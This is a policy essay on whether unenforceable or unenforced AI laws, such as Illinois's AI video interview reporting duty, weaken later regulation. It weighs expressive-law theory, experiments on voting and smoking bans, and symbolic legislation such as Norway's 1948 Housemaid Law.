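# Does passing unenforceable AI rules weaken the legitimacy of later regulation?

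## What an unenforceable rule is and what it could damage

Since January 2022, Illinois has required employers who rely solely on artificial intelligence (AI) to screen recorded video interviews to report the race and ethnicity of the applicants they turn away, interview and hire. The Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) records no reports from employers for the year to November 2024, and the department's 2023 and 2024 letters to the legislature record none for the two years before. Does passing rules like this one weaken the legitimacy of later regulation, so that firms, officials and the public take the next AI law less seriously?

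The question matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawmakers must choose between legislating on these models now and waiting until someone can check what developers do. People on both sides cite the effect on later laws, but they often mean different things by "unenforceable" and "legitimacy".

### Unenforceable, unenforced and deferred rules

A rule is unenforceable if nobody can detect, prove or punish a breach with the means available when it passes. A rule is unenforced if an agency could apply it but does not, because it lacks staff, money or will. Public health has examples of both. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, distinguish hidden behaviour, which authorities struggle to detect, from speeding, which they know how to monitor but lack the resources to police heavily enough to deter. A deferred rule has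 passed, but its duties or penalties start later. For example, California's privacy agency finalised regulations on automated decision-making in September 2025, but businesses have until January 2027 to comply in full, according to ungovr's *California*, a guide to the state's AI law.

Firms can draw different lessons from deferred, unenforced and unenforceable rules. A firm that does nothing about a deferred rule today has broken no duty. A firm that ignores an unenforced rule could face enforcement when the agency's budget or leadership changes. A firm that ignores an unenforceable rule runs little risk until the technology improves or the legislature amends the text.

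*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores AI policies on enforceability, using criteria including whether current or near-future technology can meet the technical requirements, whether the policy sets up monitoring and specifies penalties, and how much legal force it has. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* (2023) is a binding statute, but it would score badly on monitoring and penalties. It contains duties to notify applicants, explain the software, obtain consent, delete videos on request and report data, but it names no penalty and gives nobody the power to inspect.

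Outsiders cannot see some breaches of AI rules. AI companies use their most capable systems internally, for instance to speed up their own research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal use lacks the one check that public release provides, which is that companies often fix a problem once outsiders can see it. Enforcing a rule on internal use therefore depends on what the developer chooses to reveal, unless the law also gives someone a right of access.

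In other cases the regulated party decides whether the rule covers it. The Illinois reporting duty, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 102-0047* added to an older statute, applies only to an employer that relies "solely" on AI analysis to choose whom to interview in person. An employer whose recruiter glances at the software's ranking can conclude that it has nothing to report. Before the original act took effect, SHRM, the human resources association, pointed out that the act also does not define artificial intelligence. Three years of empty returns could therefore mean that every employer obeys the law or that every covered employer ignores it. This is called null compliance, where outsiders cannot tell whether a firm is breaking a rule or falls outside it. New York City's audit rule for hiring software leaves employers a similar choice.

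A rule may also be unenforceable because the government has too few staff to enforce it. California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or sway their vote. A legislative committee expected investigation and prosecution to cost the state's Department of Justice tens of thousands of dollars, which ABTL (2019), a trial lawyers' publication, took to mean less than one full-time attorney a year. It also expected courts to find that private citizens had no right to sue under the law. Even where private suits are possible, they may not make up for weak public enforcement. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) draws a parallel with American nutrition labels: consumers have no federal right to sue over them, and suits under state law have been expensive and have done little to make labels more reliable.

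A court can also block a law, which makes it unenforceable for as long as the order lasts. Texas and Florida both restricted how social media companies moderate users' posts, and federal judges suspended both laws before they took effect. In July 2024 the Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts for more analysis. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) discusses that ruling because a stronger bot law could face a similar challenge. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had objected that requiring all chatbots to identify themselves would violate the First Amendment. Firms have less reason to see a blocked law as a sign of official indifference, though, since the state is in court trying to apply it.

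Sometimes a law is poorly enforced because of the government's own intentions. In *Aspirational Laws in Action*, Depoorter and Tontrup (2023) note that the executive may deliberately ignore violations, and that legislators may fully expect weak enforcement from the start, as with many social and economic rights in international treaties. The economists Acemoglu and Jackson focus on public norms instead. In their model, a law that strongly conflicts with those norms may backfire, and gradual tightening can work better.

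### What could fall

Legitimacy is the belief that a rule or an authority deserves obedience, apart from any fear of punishment. People who worry about unenforceable rules are usually concerned with more than legitimacy. They worry about four things, each of which can decline without the others and depends on different people's opinions.

The narrowest sense of legitimacy is the felt duty to obey, which is central to the psychologist Tom Tyler's account of why people follow the law. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, call it value-based legitimacy and distinguish it from compliance, which can have other sources, such as fear. For most AI rules, the duty that matters is felt by the lawyers, engineers and executives at regulated firms who decide how much effort to put into meeting a requirement. The public's sense of duty matters when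 a rule applies to ordinary users, as a ban on deceptive bots does.

Enforcement credibility is the expectation that breaking a rule will lead to detection and punishment. This expectation is held mainly by regulated firms, and a firm can lose it without thinking any less of the law. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), an interview study of surveillance technology in private homes under a 2023 data protection law, quotes a participant: "There's a law, but no one checks." Households in the study cited the law when it supported their authority to monitor the people who worked for them, and disregarded its consent and transparency requirements. A small interview study cannot show how common this is, but it shows that an unenforced rule can still be useful to the stronger party.

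Trust in the regulator is a judgement about an agency, and it can form before any particular rule is passed and last after that rule is gone. The public, the regulated firms and the legislators who vote on the agency's budget all make such judgements. Levi and colleagues trace trust in government to the motives of its leaders, its performance and its administrative competence, and they count consistent and fair enforcement as a sign of competence. They tested the wider model on a 2005 survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries. Respondents who saw their government as trustworthy and fair were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. If the model is right, non-enforcement could lead people to conclude that the agency is incompetent, then trust it less, and then feel less bound by its rules. But the survey measured attitudes to whole governments at one point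 in time, so it cannot show that a single unenforced rule starts this process.

Political support for a later statute depends on legislators, and on the voters and lobbies they listen to. A 2025 bill to strengthen California's bot law provides a partial test. It would have let public prosecutors seek up to $1,000 per violation, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) explains. The bill passed the Assembly by 77 votes to 2, but a Senate committee held it back on 29 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). Seven years with a weak law had clearly not turned Assembly members against a stronger one, but the vote doesn't show whether those years had made them more supportive.

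An unenforceable rule could also weaken officials' confidence in their own authority. The criminologists Bottoms and Tankebe describe legitimacy as a dialogue in which power-holders claim the right to rule and audiences respond. Officials who have spent years unable to apply a rule may claim that right with less conviction when they next regulate, and firms may notice.

There is no reason to expect all four to rise or fall together. Tyler and Mentovich review research in which threats of punishment undermine people's own commitment to rules. If the same holds inside companies, a vigorous regulator could make enforcement more credible while weakening the felt duty to obey. A neglected rule could do the reverse, or it could leave firms scornful and legislators eager to try again. The claim that legitimacy fell is therefore hard to test until someone specifies which of the four fell, and among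 whom.

### The erosion claim and the stepping-stone claim

The erosion claim is that passing rules that go unenforced makes later rules less respected, less obeyed or harder to pass. Depoorter and Tontrup cite the legal scholars Lawrence Friedman and Frederick Schauer for its general form, that people who see widespread law-breaking may lose respect for legal rules more broadly. The claim requires a spillover, where the way one law is treated affects how much people respect or obey a different law. If firms ignore an unenforceable reporting duty but keep obeying every other law, the legislature has wasted its time but hasn't weakened those other laws.

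The stepping-stone claim is that a weak or unenforced first rule makes a stronger later rule easier to pass and apply. Its supporters say even an unenforced right can set a goal for society, draw attention to a cause and mobilise people behind it. Some also point to expressive effects, which are changes in behaviour or norms that come from what a law says rather than from its penalties.

A similar disagreement arose when the Illinois House debated the original video interview bill. TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing* reports that one legislator, Andrade, defended the bill as a first step towards regulating a practice already in wide use. Another, Flowers, replied that it gave employers "a way out". She feared that a weak law would license the use of AI in hiring. This differs slightly from the erosion claim, because it could happen even if every employer obeyed the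 law.

### Evidence that could separate them

Both sides can agree that firms widely ignore a first law, so low compliance with it does little to settle their disagreement. Yet most of the available evidence measures compliance, and even this is hard to measure under null compliance.

A real test has to measure how well firms obey a later or different law, how quickly that law passes, or how readily firms accept the agency's decisions under it. It also has to compare the result with a case where no first law was passed. For example, one of two similar states might enact an unenforceable AI reporting duty while the other does nothing. Both later adopt the same strict law with the same enforcement budget. If firms in the first state comply less, that favours the erosion claim. If they comply more, or if the first state adopted the strict law sooner, that favours the stepping-stone claim. The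 result could also be mixed, if the first state adopted the strict law sooner but its firms obey it less.

Real states are never this well matched. The states that pass weak AI laws are probably the ones most interested in regulating AI, so they would tend to pass stronger laws later in any case. A simple before-and-after history will therefore make the stepping-stone claim look stronger than it is. In Illinois, for example, the law firm Hinshaw's *Illinois Adopts AI-in-Employment Regulations* describes how the state went on from the video interview act to broader limits on AI in employment, with draft rules from its human rights department. The earlier act may have helped, but Illinois may equally have been going to regulate AI in hiring whatever happened to the first attempt.

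Two sets of experiments each meet one of the requirements. Depoorter and Tontrup compared an unenforced rule with no rule. In a bistro in Lower Saxony, Germany, they randomly varied whether the back room was a designated smoking area or fell under the public smoking ban, which the staff never enforced there. Guests smoked in both conditions. Non-smokers left earlier and spent less when the ban applied, even though there was less smoke in the air. This suggests they were bothered by the violation of a right they had been indifferent to before. But the experiment did not test whether the unenforced ban lowered guests' respect for later health laws. Depoorter and Tontrup suggest that the annoyance might even push people to demand enforcement, which would support the stepping-stone argument.

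*Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups* (Nadler, 2017) describes an experiment in which people who read newspaper articles about unjust laws later reported more willingness to break unrelated laws, for example by stealing office supplies or drinking under age. In another, people who thought the outcome of an abortion trial was highly unjust were more likely to steal a pen afterwards. Unenforceable AI rules would need a similar spillover effect to weaken the legitimacy of later regulation, but in these experiments the trigger was injustice rather than a lack of enforcement. A compliance officer can find a reporting duty pointless without finding it unjust, and these experiments don't show that pointlessness has the same effect.

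The "no first law" comparison also depends on an unstated political judgement about what would have happened if the Illinois bill had failed. The state might have gone without any rule on AI interviews for years, or it might have passed a better one the following session. The case for a weak law is much stronger if the alternative was years without a rule, but compliance data cannot show which alternative legislators faced.

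## How laws change behaviour without punishment

The stepping-stone claim assumes that a rule can have some effect before anyone enforces it. Since the 1990s, legal scholars and economists have proposed several explanations of how this could happen, known as expressive theories of law. These theories depend on different conditions, and a rule may meet some but not others if nobody can check compliance.

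### Why anyone would follow a rule with no penalty

People may read a law as a signal of what others approve. Cass Sunstein argued in 1996 that laws can shape what people want by marking some conduct as undesirable. Robert Cooter, whose work Depoorter and Tontrup also discuss, argues that people may adopt the values behind a law, or that the law may move a community from one settled pattern of behaviour to a better one. His example is Berkeley, California, where many dog owners apparently cleaned up after their dogs even though the city hardly enforced its "pooper-scooper" law. An owner who hears of the law infers that the neighbours mind the mess, and the neighbours feel freer to complain. Funk (2004), in *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, dismisses the Berkeley account as story-telling because nobody had figures from before the law or from a similar city without one.

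An experiment by the economists Tyran and Feld gives the idea better support. Players in groups of three decided how much to pay into a common pot, and each player always earned more by holding back. Some groups could vote to deduct money from anyone who held back, though too little to make holding back unprofitable. McAdams and Nadler (2003) report in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* that players with this option contributed about three times as much as players with no deduction or players on whom the experimenters imposed the same deduction. They suggest that a vote for the rule reveals an intention to contribute. If so, the imposed rule failed because players learned nothing from it about one another's intentions.

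The legal scholar Richard McAdams starts instead from situations in which people want to avoid a clash but disagree about who should give way. The economist Thomas Schelling's example was a broken traffic light. Two drivers each want to go first but would rather wait than collide. If a bystander steps into the road and waves one of them through, both will probably follow the signal, although the bystander cannot fine anybody. Each driver expects the other to follow it, and ignoring it alone could cause a crash. The bystander has created a focal point, an outcome that everyone expects the others to choose because it stands out. McAdams argues that a law can do the same because it is public.

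The theory applies only where both sides lose from a clash. It does not cover a developer that owes a regulator a safety report, because the developer gains nothing by meeting the regulator's expectations unless somebody is prepared to confront it. A law could still help rival developers settle on one format for such reports if they all wanted a common format but could not agree on one.

A law can also carry information about risk. Dharmapala and McAdams suggest that a smoking ban may reveal something about the dangers of smoke, so that people change their behaviour because of the danger. This requires people to think legislators know something they don't, which is plausible for second-hand smoke. Developers of frontier AI usually know more about their own models than legislators do, so any such effect would have to be on users, investors or insurers.

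The last mechanism is social image. People care what others conclude about their character, and breaking the law gives others more evidence about it. Someone who drives slightly over the alcohol limit has done almost the same thing as someone slightly under it, but has also shown a willingness to risk a conviction.

Frederick Schauer, the main sceptic, argues in *The Force of Law* (2015) that much apparent obedience is people doing what they would have done anyway. Hardly anyone needs a statute to refrain from murder, for example. Obedience in the strict sense means doing something one otherwise would not do, because the law requires it. Schauer thinks this is uncommon enough that law depends heavily on coercion. In *Law, Coercion, and Expression* (2015), a review of Schauer's book and McAdams's *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), Rasmusen observes that nobody thinks penalties explain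 all compliance and doubts that they are even the typical motive. The disagreement is therefore about how much compliance depends on penalties. Answering Schauer requires evidence that people's judgements or conduct change with the law while the penalty stays the same or close to zero.

### Opinions on either side of a legal limit

Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, measured the effect of laws on social norms in experiments with about 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China. They chose laws with numerical thresholds, such as a minimum age of 18 for buying beer. Without the law, few people would think it much worse to sell beer to a customer aged 17 years and 11 months than to one aged 18 years and 1 month. If opinion changes sharply at exactly 18, the law is the likely cause.

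In the 2021 working paper that preceded the article, about 5,800 people in Britain and China read short stories about a person near such a limit and rated how appropriate the person's behaviour was. Each participant saw one version of each story, and the versions differed only in the number. Most participants could win £30 by matching the answer most others gave, which rewarded them for reporting the general view rather than their own. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate).

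In the British samples, the average rating fell by 0.74 to 1.10 at the legal limit for sex with someone near the age of consent, selling alcohol to a youth, and carrying undeclared cash across a border. Moving a month or two further from the limit on the same side made almost no difference. The drops were smaller for drink driving (0.38 to 0.61) and speeding (0.27 to 0.78), and among students the estimated effect for speeding was indistinguishable from zero. Thresholds with no legal meaning produced no such drops, and the Chinese results were similar. However, participants were judging stories, and the experiments did not test whether anyone drove more slowly as a result.

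Lane and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of social image, and the model has a direct bearing on unenforceable rules. It gives each person two audiences. Acquaintances see everything the person does, while strangers see only a criminal record. Let p be the chance that the authorities catch and record a breach, K the penalty, C the esteem that strangers give to someone with a clean record, and B the esteem that people give to a known violator. Someone who steps just over the limit then loses

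(a fall in esteem among acquaintances) + p × (C − B).

In this model, acquaintances lower their opinion of a violator because the person broke the law despite an expected cost of p × (K + C − B). If the probability of detection, p, is zero, the expected cost is also zero, however large the fine, K. Acquaintances then learn nothing new about the violator and strangers never hear of the breach, so the law changes no one's standing. If K is zero but p is not, some of the effect remains, because a public record of the breach, such as a published list of violators, still lowers the violator's standing.

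Lane and colleagues found suggestive evidence for this. Differences between the five kinds of conduct appeared to follow people's beliefs about how well the police can detect a breach and to what extent breaches are deliberate. But the model deliberately leaves out the other mechanisms. It assumes that the law conveys no information about risks or about what others think, so it cannot rule out that an undetectable breach still feels wrong because everyone knows it is illegal.

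### Following a spinner

McAdams and Nadler tested whether a recommendation that nobody enforces can settle a conflict. Pairs of students chose whether to insist or to defer. If both deferred, each earned $1. If only one insisted, that student earned $2 and the other earned nothing. If both insisted, each lost $1. Of the 103 students, eight acted as leaders instead of playing. Players faced a new opponent in each of about nine rounds and knew the options only by neutral labels.

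In one version, the experimenter spun a spinner in front of everyone before each round, and it landed on one of the two outcomes in which one player insists and the other defers. In others, a student drawn by lot or chosen for a high score in a quiz on a recent election wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. Players were free to ignore the message. Without a message, they made the choice it would have recommended 51% of the time, about what chance would give. The rate was 65% with the spinner, 74% with the student drawn by lot and 76% with the student chosen by quiz score.

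Before the spin, both players gain from a habit of following the random signal, because it lets them avoid a costly clash. Once the spinner has stopped, following it means that one player gets nothing while the other takes $2. The player told to defer therefore had a reason to defy the message, yet the message raised compliance by a similar amount whether it recommended deferring or insisting. Players also rated opponents who followed the recommendation as fairer (5.3 on a seven-point scale, against 4.5 for those who didn't), so within an hour a rule with almost no authority behind it had gained a little moral weight.

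The choice of messenger mattered less. The leader chosen by quiz did significantly better than the spinner, while the leader drawn by lot fell just short of a significant difference from it. The gap between the two leaders was negligible. McAdams and Nadler suspect that a stronger form of legitimacy than a quiz score would have had a larger effect.

### Voting laws with little or no penalty

Voting laws provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Funk studied Swiss cantons that required citizens to vote and fined them a token amount for staying away, usually one franc, or less than a dollar. Five cantons had such a rule in 1951, and four later repealed it. Funk compared turnout before and after repeal with turnout in the other cantons, for national parliamentary elections between 1951 and 1999. Repeal lowered turnout by six to ten percentage points on average, depending on whether the calculation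 weighted cantons by population.

A fine of one franc seems too small to explain this, and Funk could check by looking at postal voting, which cantons introduced over the same period. Postal voting saved voters trouble worth far more than one franc but had no significant effect on turnout, so voters were unlikely to have been responding to the size of the fine.

The result is less solid than the average suggests. Turnout fell by 16 to 18 points in Aargau, by 5 to 11 in Thurgau and St. Gallen, and not measurably in Zurich. Some cantons also seem to have repealed the duty because people had already stopped voting, so the fall may have come before the repeal. When Funk allowed each canton its own long-run trend, only Aargau, where most citizens still voted when the duty ended, kept a large and consistent effect. Across the four cantons, the size of the drop correlated at more than 0.9 with turnout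 before repeal, which suggests that the legal duty was sustaining a habit people already had. Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim (2010), in *Inexpressive Law*, model the opposite case, in which a new law conflicts with a stubborn social norm and fails to change it. For AI, this favours rules that put existing good practice into law over rules that demand something few developers do.

Zurich also raised its fine for not voting to ten francs. Funk cautiously suggests that people then saw the fine as a price rather than a reproach, and could pay it without guilt. A small, badly chosen penalty could therefore be less effective than a purely symbolic one.

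The cantons Funk studied did enforce their law, though the penalties were trivial. Officials billed non-voters each year or added the fine to their taxes, and in earlier times a district officer came to the door. Funk accepts that this reminded citizens of the duty and that the collectors knew who had not voted. In Lane and colleagues' model, the penalty (K) was close to zero while the probability of detection (p) was high. The Swiss evidence therefore supports laws with trivial penalties and good detection, which is the reverse of the usual situation with unenforceable AI rules. *Expressive Enforcement*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that much of a law's expressive effect comes from how officials enforce it.

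The Indian state of Karnataka comes closer to a pure test because in 2015 it made voting compulsory in village council elections and deliberately attached no penalty. According to ScienceBlog's *Unenforced Voting Laws Can Still Boost Turnout*, Shane Singh and Reshikesav Rajan compared the change in turnout there with the change in four states that had no such law. They estimated that the law raised turnout by between 6.5 and 14.4 percentage points, and found no sign that a new "none of the above" option on ballots accounted for the gain. This fits the idea that a law signals what others approve of, but the social-image model cannot easily explain it. Major news outlets had covered the law, so people knew about it. The same cannot be assumed of most AI reporting duties.

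It is less clear how long such an effect lasts. Singh also took part in a cross-country comparison, which the University of Georgia's *Enforcement key to mandatory voting* summarises. Compulsory voting raised turnout even without enforcement, and the size of the fine made no visible difference, but Singh concluded that keeping turnout high over time requires credible enforcement. If that pattern holds more widely, an unenforced first law can make people readier to comply with a stronger one only for a limited time, and little of that effect may remain if the stronger law arrives ten years later.

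### A smoking ban in a bistro

In a German bistro experiment, Depoorter and Tontrup found some obedience and some resentment in the same room. On some days, a sign on the door marked the back room as a legal smoking area. On the other days, a smoking ban applied there but staff did not enforce it. Staff did enforce the ban in the front room, which served as a third condition for comparison. The researchers ran each condition on one Friday, one Saturday and one Sunday over three weekends, and recorded 244 groups of non-smokers. They counted each group as one observation because people who arrive together usually leave together.

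| Arrangement | Groups | Smoke particles per cm³ | Minutes stayed | Spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back room, smoking banned but not stopped | 76 | 32,117 | 53.9 | €6.79 |
| Back room, smoking allowed | 81 | 40,230 | 66.1 | €10.15 |
| Front room, ban enforced | 87 | about 4,000 | 69.3 | €9.67 |

Smoke levels in the back room were 25.2% higher when the sign allowed smoking than when it banned it. Guests could neither see nor hear the air monitor, so it could not have influenced their behaviour. When the back room allowed smoking, 73 of the 81 non-smoking groups (90%) shared it with someone who smoked during their visit, compared with 54 of 76 (71%) under the ban. The ban seems to have persuaded some smokers to hold back, even though staff openly ignored it and there were ashtrays on the tables. This is a modest success for unenforced rules, but the air in the back room held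 about eight times as many particles as the air in the front.

When smoking was banned, non-smokers left 12 minutes earlier and spent a third less. Under the ban, groups who met a smoker left after about 52 minutes and spent €6.07 a head, compared with 59 minutes and €8.52 for groups who didn't. Interviews at the door suggested that the ban had not changed the non-smokers' views on smoking or made them more sensitive to it. They had chosen the smoky room even though a smoke-free one was available next door.

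The sample of 244 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers assigned each arrangement to whole days, and each had only three. An unusual Saturday could have affected dozens of groups at once, but the main statistical tests treat the groups as independent. Depoorter and Tontrup report that the pattern was the same on all three weekends, which helps, but nine days in one bistro is limited evidence for a theory of law.

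Critics of unenforced rules can point to the harm the ban did to the people it was meant to help. Judging by their behaviour, non-smokers were worse off with a right that others openly violated than with no right at all. Supporters can cite Depoorter and Tontrup's suggestion that annoyance at violations may turn into pressure for enforcement, and that smokers who expect a reprimand may stop of their own accord. But the experiment gives some reason to doubt that this pressure would develop, because guests left without the researchers ever seeing a non-smoker frown, cough or say anything to a smoker.

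Depoorter and Tontrup conclude that guests objected to the violation of their own right, not to lawbreaking in general. Ninety per cent of front-room guests said they knew that people were breaking the rule in the back, and it didn't bother them. Smokers who happened not to be smoking that day were also unmoved by the violations. This makes a grievance about unenforced AI rules less likely, because the people whom such rules protect often cannot tell that anyone has broken them. Job applicants whom Illinois employers reject after an AI-scored interview, for example, cannot see a violation the way a guest can see someone smoking.

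### When an unenforced law is worth passing

If some people obey a law simply because it exists, a government might sensibly pass one and never enforce it. *A Theory of Unenforced Laws* (Miceli and Mungan, 2021) models a government that can leave an act legal, ban it and enforce the ban, or ban it without enforcement. In the model, passing a law is costly, and a fraction of the population complies reflexively once the government announces it. Any of the three policies can be best, depending on how harmful the act is and how large that fraction is.

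Suppose 100 firms are doing something harmful, and 30 of them would stop as soon as a law forbade it. Passing the law costs 60, in the same units as the harm. Enforcing it costs another 400 and stops all 100 firms. The total cost to society then depends on the harm each firm does, minus what the firm gains.

| Net harm per firm | No law | Law without enforcement | Law with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
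| 1 | 100 | 130 | 460 |
| 4 | 400 | 340 | 460 |
| 8 | 800 | 620 | 460 |

When the harm per firm is 1, the unenforced law prevents 30 units of harm and costs 60 to pass, so passing no law is better. When it is 4, the unenforced law is best. It prevents 120 units of harm at a cost of 60, while stopping the other 70 firms would prevent another 280 and cost 400. When it is 8, the remaining firms do enough harm to justify the cost of enforcement. With these figures, the unenforced law is the best choice when the harm per firm is between 2 and about 5.7.

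That range depends on 30 firms complying reflexively. If only 10 did, the unenforced law would never be the best choice. At a harm of 4 it would cost 420 in total, against 400 for no law, and once the harm is large enough to justify any law, an enforced one would cost less.

The example can also illustrate the dispute between the erosion and stepping-stone claims. Suppose the government passes the unenforced law at a harm of 4, saving 60 compared with no law, and then faces a second problem of the same size. If firms saw that nothing happened to those who ignored the first law, and only 10 now comply by habit, the government's best response to the second problem is to do nothing, at a cost of 400. The cost would have been 340 had the share stayed at 30. This loss of 60 cancels the entire gain from the first law, and each further problem of this kind adds another loss. If the first law instead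 raised the share to 50, the second problem would cost 260, which is 80 less than with a constant share. A change of 20 in the share of firms that obey by habit can therefore matter more than the first law's direct effect. The experiments on voting and smoking do not measure this change, because none of them follows the same people to a second law.

### From people to firms

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students, voters, bistro guests and online survey panels. AI rules mostly bind companies, where there are reasons to expect a weaker effect. Voting and putting out a cigarette are low-stakes acts that take an hour and a second respectively. Hoeft (2025) writes that at low stakes, legal norms simplify a decision rather than add another consideration to it. A person who follows the rule does not have to weigh everything up. A company facing a months-long delay to a product has a strong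 reason to do so, and can pay lawyers to do it.

Competition makes this worse. Depoorter and Tontrup cite work by Bhattacharya and Daouk on insider trading, which found that an unenforced ban can leave law-abiding traders worse off than no ban would, because violators harm them. The same could happen with an AI rule that careful developers follow and careless ones ignore. The careful developers would bear the cost of complying and fall behind their competitors, and they may decide not to comply voluntarily again, as the 30 firms do in the example above.

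However, some people inside a company want it to behave well. A safety engineer or lawyer who argues for a test can cite a statute, even one that no regulator could enforce, much as McAdams expects a smoking ban to embolden a non-smoker. Colleagues can also see breaches that outsiders cannot. How much this affects the company's behaviour depends on whether anyone with authority there supports the engineer or lawyer, which the experiments cannot settle.

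The bistro study does include one firm, the bistro itself. Its managers could have been fined for tolerating smoke in the back room without the sign, but inspections were rare, and *Der Spiegel* reported in 2008 that more than 60% of German establishments had broken the law. The managers enforced the ban strictly in the front room, where the guests who cared about smoke sat, and ignored it in the back, where they wanted to keep the smokers happy. This looks like commercial judgement rather than automatic obedience. The bistro also lost business from non-smokers who went home early, although the experiment did not count what smokers spent.

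The bistro suffered those consequences because its guests could see the cigarettes. Customers, employees and investors could put similar pressure on an AI company if they knew it had broken a rule. The Illinois letters that record no reports from employers do not name any employer that should have filed one, so applicants, rivals and investors cannot think worse of a particular employer.

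## Symbolic legislation and what follows it

The Illinois legislators who passed a reporting duty with no penalty could have foreseen that employers might ignore it. Scholars call laws symbolic legislation when legislators pass them mainly to show concern or take a side, with little expectation that anyone will apply them. This research matters for later regulation because it explains who gains from a law that no one applies and therefore has little reason to ask for a better one.

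### Who gains from an idle law

In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the political scientist Murray Edelman asked why American laws against business abuses were so popular when the regulated companies often did well under them. He argued that the public and the companies want different things from the same law. Most people are unorganised and follow the matter from a distance. They want to know that somebody is dealing with a threat, and the passing of a law reassures them. Companies are organised, and they care about the rates, licences and exemptions that officials settle afterwards, when few outsiders are watching. The companies get the material benefits, while the reassured public presses less for stronger rules.

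*Symbolic Crusade* (1963), the sociologist Joseph Gusfield's study of the American temperance movement, describes a different benefit of symbolic laws. It argues that the campaign against alcohol was partly a contest over status between an older Protestant middle class and Catholic immigrants in the cities. The reformers gained from National Prohibition even though many people broke it, because the law marked the Protestant middle class's way of life as the respectable one.

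Neither account favours the stepping-stone claim. In Murray Edelman's account, voters do not notice that the law is unenforced. In Gusfield's, reformers notice but already have much of what they wanted. Still, it is hard to show that any particular law was symbolic. Legislators rarely say that they expect a law to fail, and laws also fail because their drafters misjudged the subject or a later government cut the budget.

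### The Norwegian Housemaid Law

The best-known study of such a law comes from Norway, where a 1948 act on domestic workers took effect in January 1949. A Swedish parliamentary committee, Andra lagutskottet (1950), summarised its main terms. A maid's ordinary working day could last at most ten hours, including meal breaks, and had to fall between 7:00 and 19:30. She was entitled to time off every other Sunday or public holiday, and from 14:00 on one fixed weekday each week. According to *Lovers virkning*, part of a University of Oslo thesis on the effects of laws, employers also had to pay for overtime and settle wages every fortnight, and either side could demand a written contract.

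The law gave maids little means of enforcing any of this. *Lovers virkning* describes it as a compromise in which supporters got a law that seemed to protect maids and opponents got one without effective enforcement rules. Even good penalties would have been hard to use, because a maid who complained was accusing the person in whose home she worked, usually with no written contract to rely on. In 1947 a Swedish minister rejected a limit on domestic working hours partly because the nature of housework would make it difficult to apply. Finland's 1949 law closely resembled Norway's but required employers to keep a record of hours and time off, which created some evidence.

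In 1950 the sociologist Vilhelm Aubert and two colleagues, Torstein Eckhoff and Knut Sveri, had interviewers question 218 housewives and 221 maids in Oslo. Vicente y Guerrero (2015), in *Nacimiento y primeros pasos de la Sociología del Derecho en Noruega*, reports that the ten-hour limit was observed in only half of the cases, and that a tenth of the maids worked twelve hours or more. A fifth of the maids had no fixed Sunday off, a quarter had no fixed weekday off, and only a small minority had a written contract.

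Many of those interviewed knew little about the law. Eighteen per cent had not heard of it, and a third of the maids and a quarter of the housewives could not name a single provision unprompted. Those who knew more about the law behaved much like those who knew less. When interviewers asked what had caused recent changes in maids' working conditions, only 2% mentioned the law. Most households that kept within ten hours were therefore probably not obeying the law in Schauer's strict sense, because they would have kept to those hours anyway.

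The law was only about a year old, so the results might have improved with time. Six years later Eckhoff led a similar survey in Bergen, Trondheim and Stavanger and found much the same, except that people who knew the rules now followed them somewhat more. That may be because conscientious employers are the ones who look up the law. The surveys covered different cities, so comparing them cannot measure change precisely, but the second gives no sign that people obey an unenforced law more as they get used to it. A voting law with no penalty did seem to change behaviour in Karnataka, but major news outlets had covered it. The Norwegian law asked for private, daily and costly changes from people who often did not know what it required.

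In *Kriminalisering og moralpåvirkning i den næringsrettslige lovgivning*, Aubert asked Oslo businesspeople about price and rationing rules to learn what happens when legal rules regulate new conduct without an established morality behind them. Vicente y Guerrero notes that Norway's price-control law, which Aubert studied, stayed on the books after the war, but the authorities stopped applying it and it lost all practical effect.

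Aubert concluded that the Housemaid Law had a latent function, meaning a social effect other than its official purpose. The law solemnly stated ideals of social progress and equality, and let politicians who disagreed about those ideals each claim a result. The parliamentary history supports this reading. But the claim is hard to disprove, because anyone can credit a failed law with a hidden function afterwards.

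The law was due to expire at the end of 1951, so politicians could not forget it. The government appointed a committee on domestic workers in 1954, which reported in 1960, and the law was revised in 1963. The current Norwegian regulation, the Arbeids- og inkluderingsdepartementet's *Forskrift om arbeid i arbeidsgivers hjem og husholdning* (2022), makes a written contract compulsory, whereas in 1948 one was required only if either side asked for it. The stepping-stone claim predicts this kind of progress, although the first revision took fourteen years and nobody can say how much the original law contributed.

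The law also influenced Sweden before anyone knew whether it worked. Sweden's labour market board supported statutory working hours for maids in principle, but recommended extending the existing Swedish law, which regulated only time off, mainly because Norway and Finland had just tried a new approach. The minister agreed that Sweden should wait for their experience, and Andra lagutskottet endorsed a three-year extension. Another inquiry, SOU (1968), was still proposing a law on working hours in domestic work in December 1968. Waiting for evidence was reasonable, but Sweden postponed its own law partly because of a Norwegian law that half of Oslo's households did not follow.

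### A clean air rule too strict to apply

A law can also go unused because it demands too much. In "The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation" (1990), the legal scholar John Dwyer examined section 112 of the US Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1970 to control hazardous air pollutants. Giovinazzo (2019) quotes Dwyer's verdict that such provisions were "more symbolic than functional". They promised a risk-free environment without explaining how to achieve it. Dwyer argued that legislators gained credit for protecting health while the regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), faced the costs.

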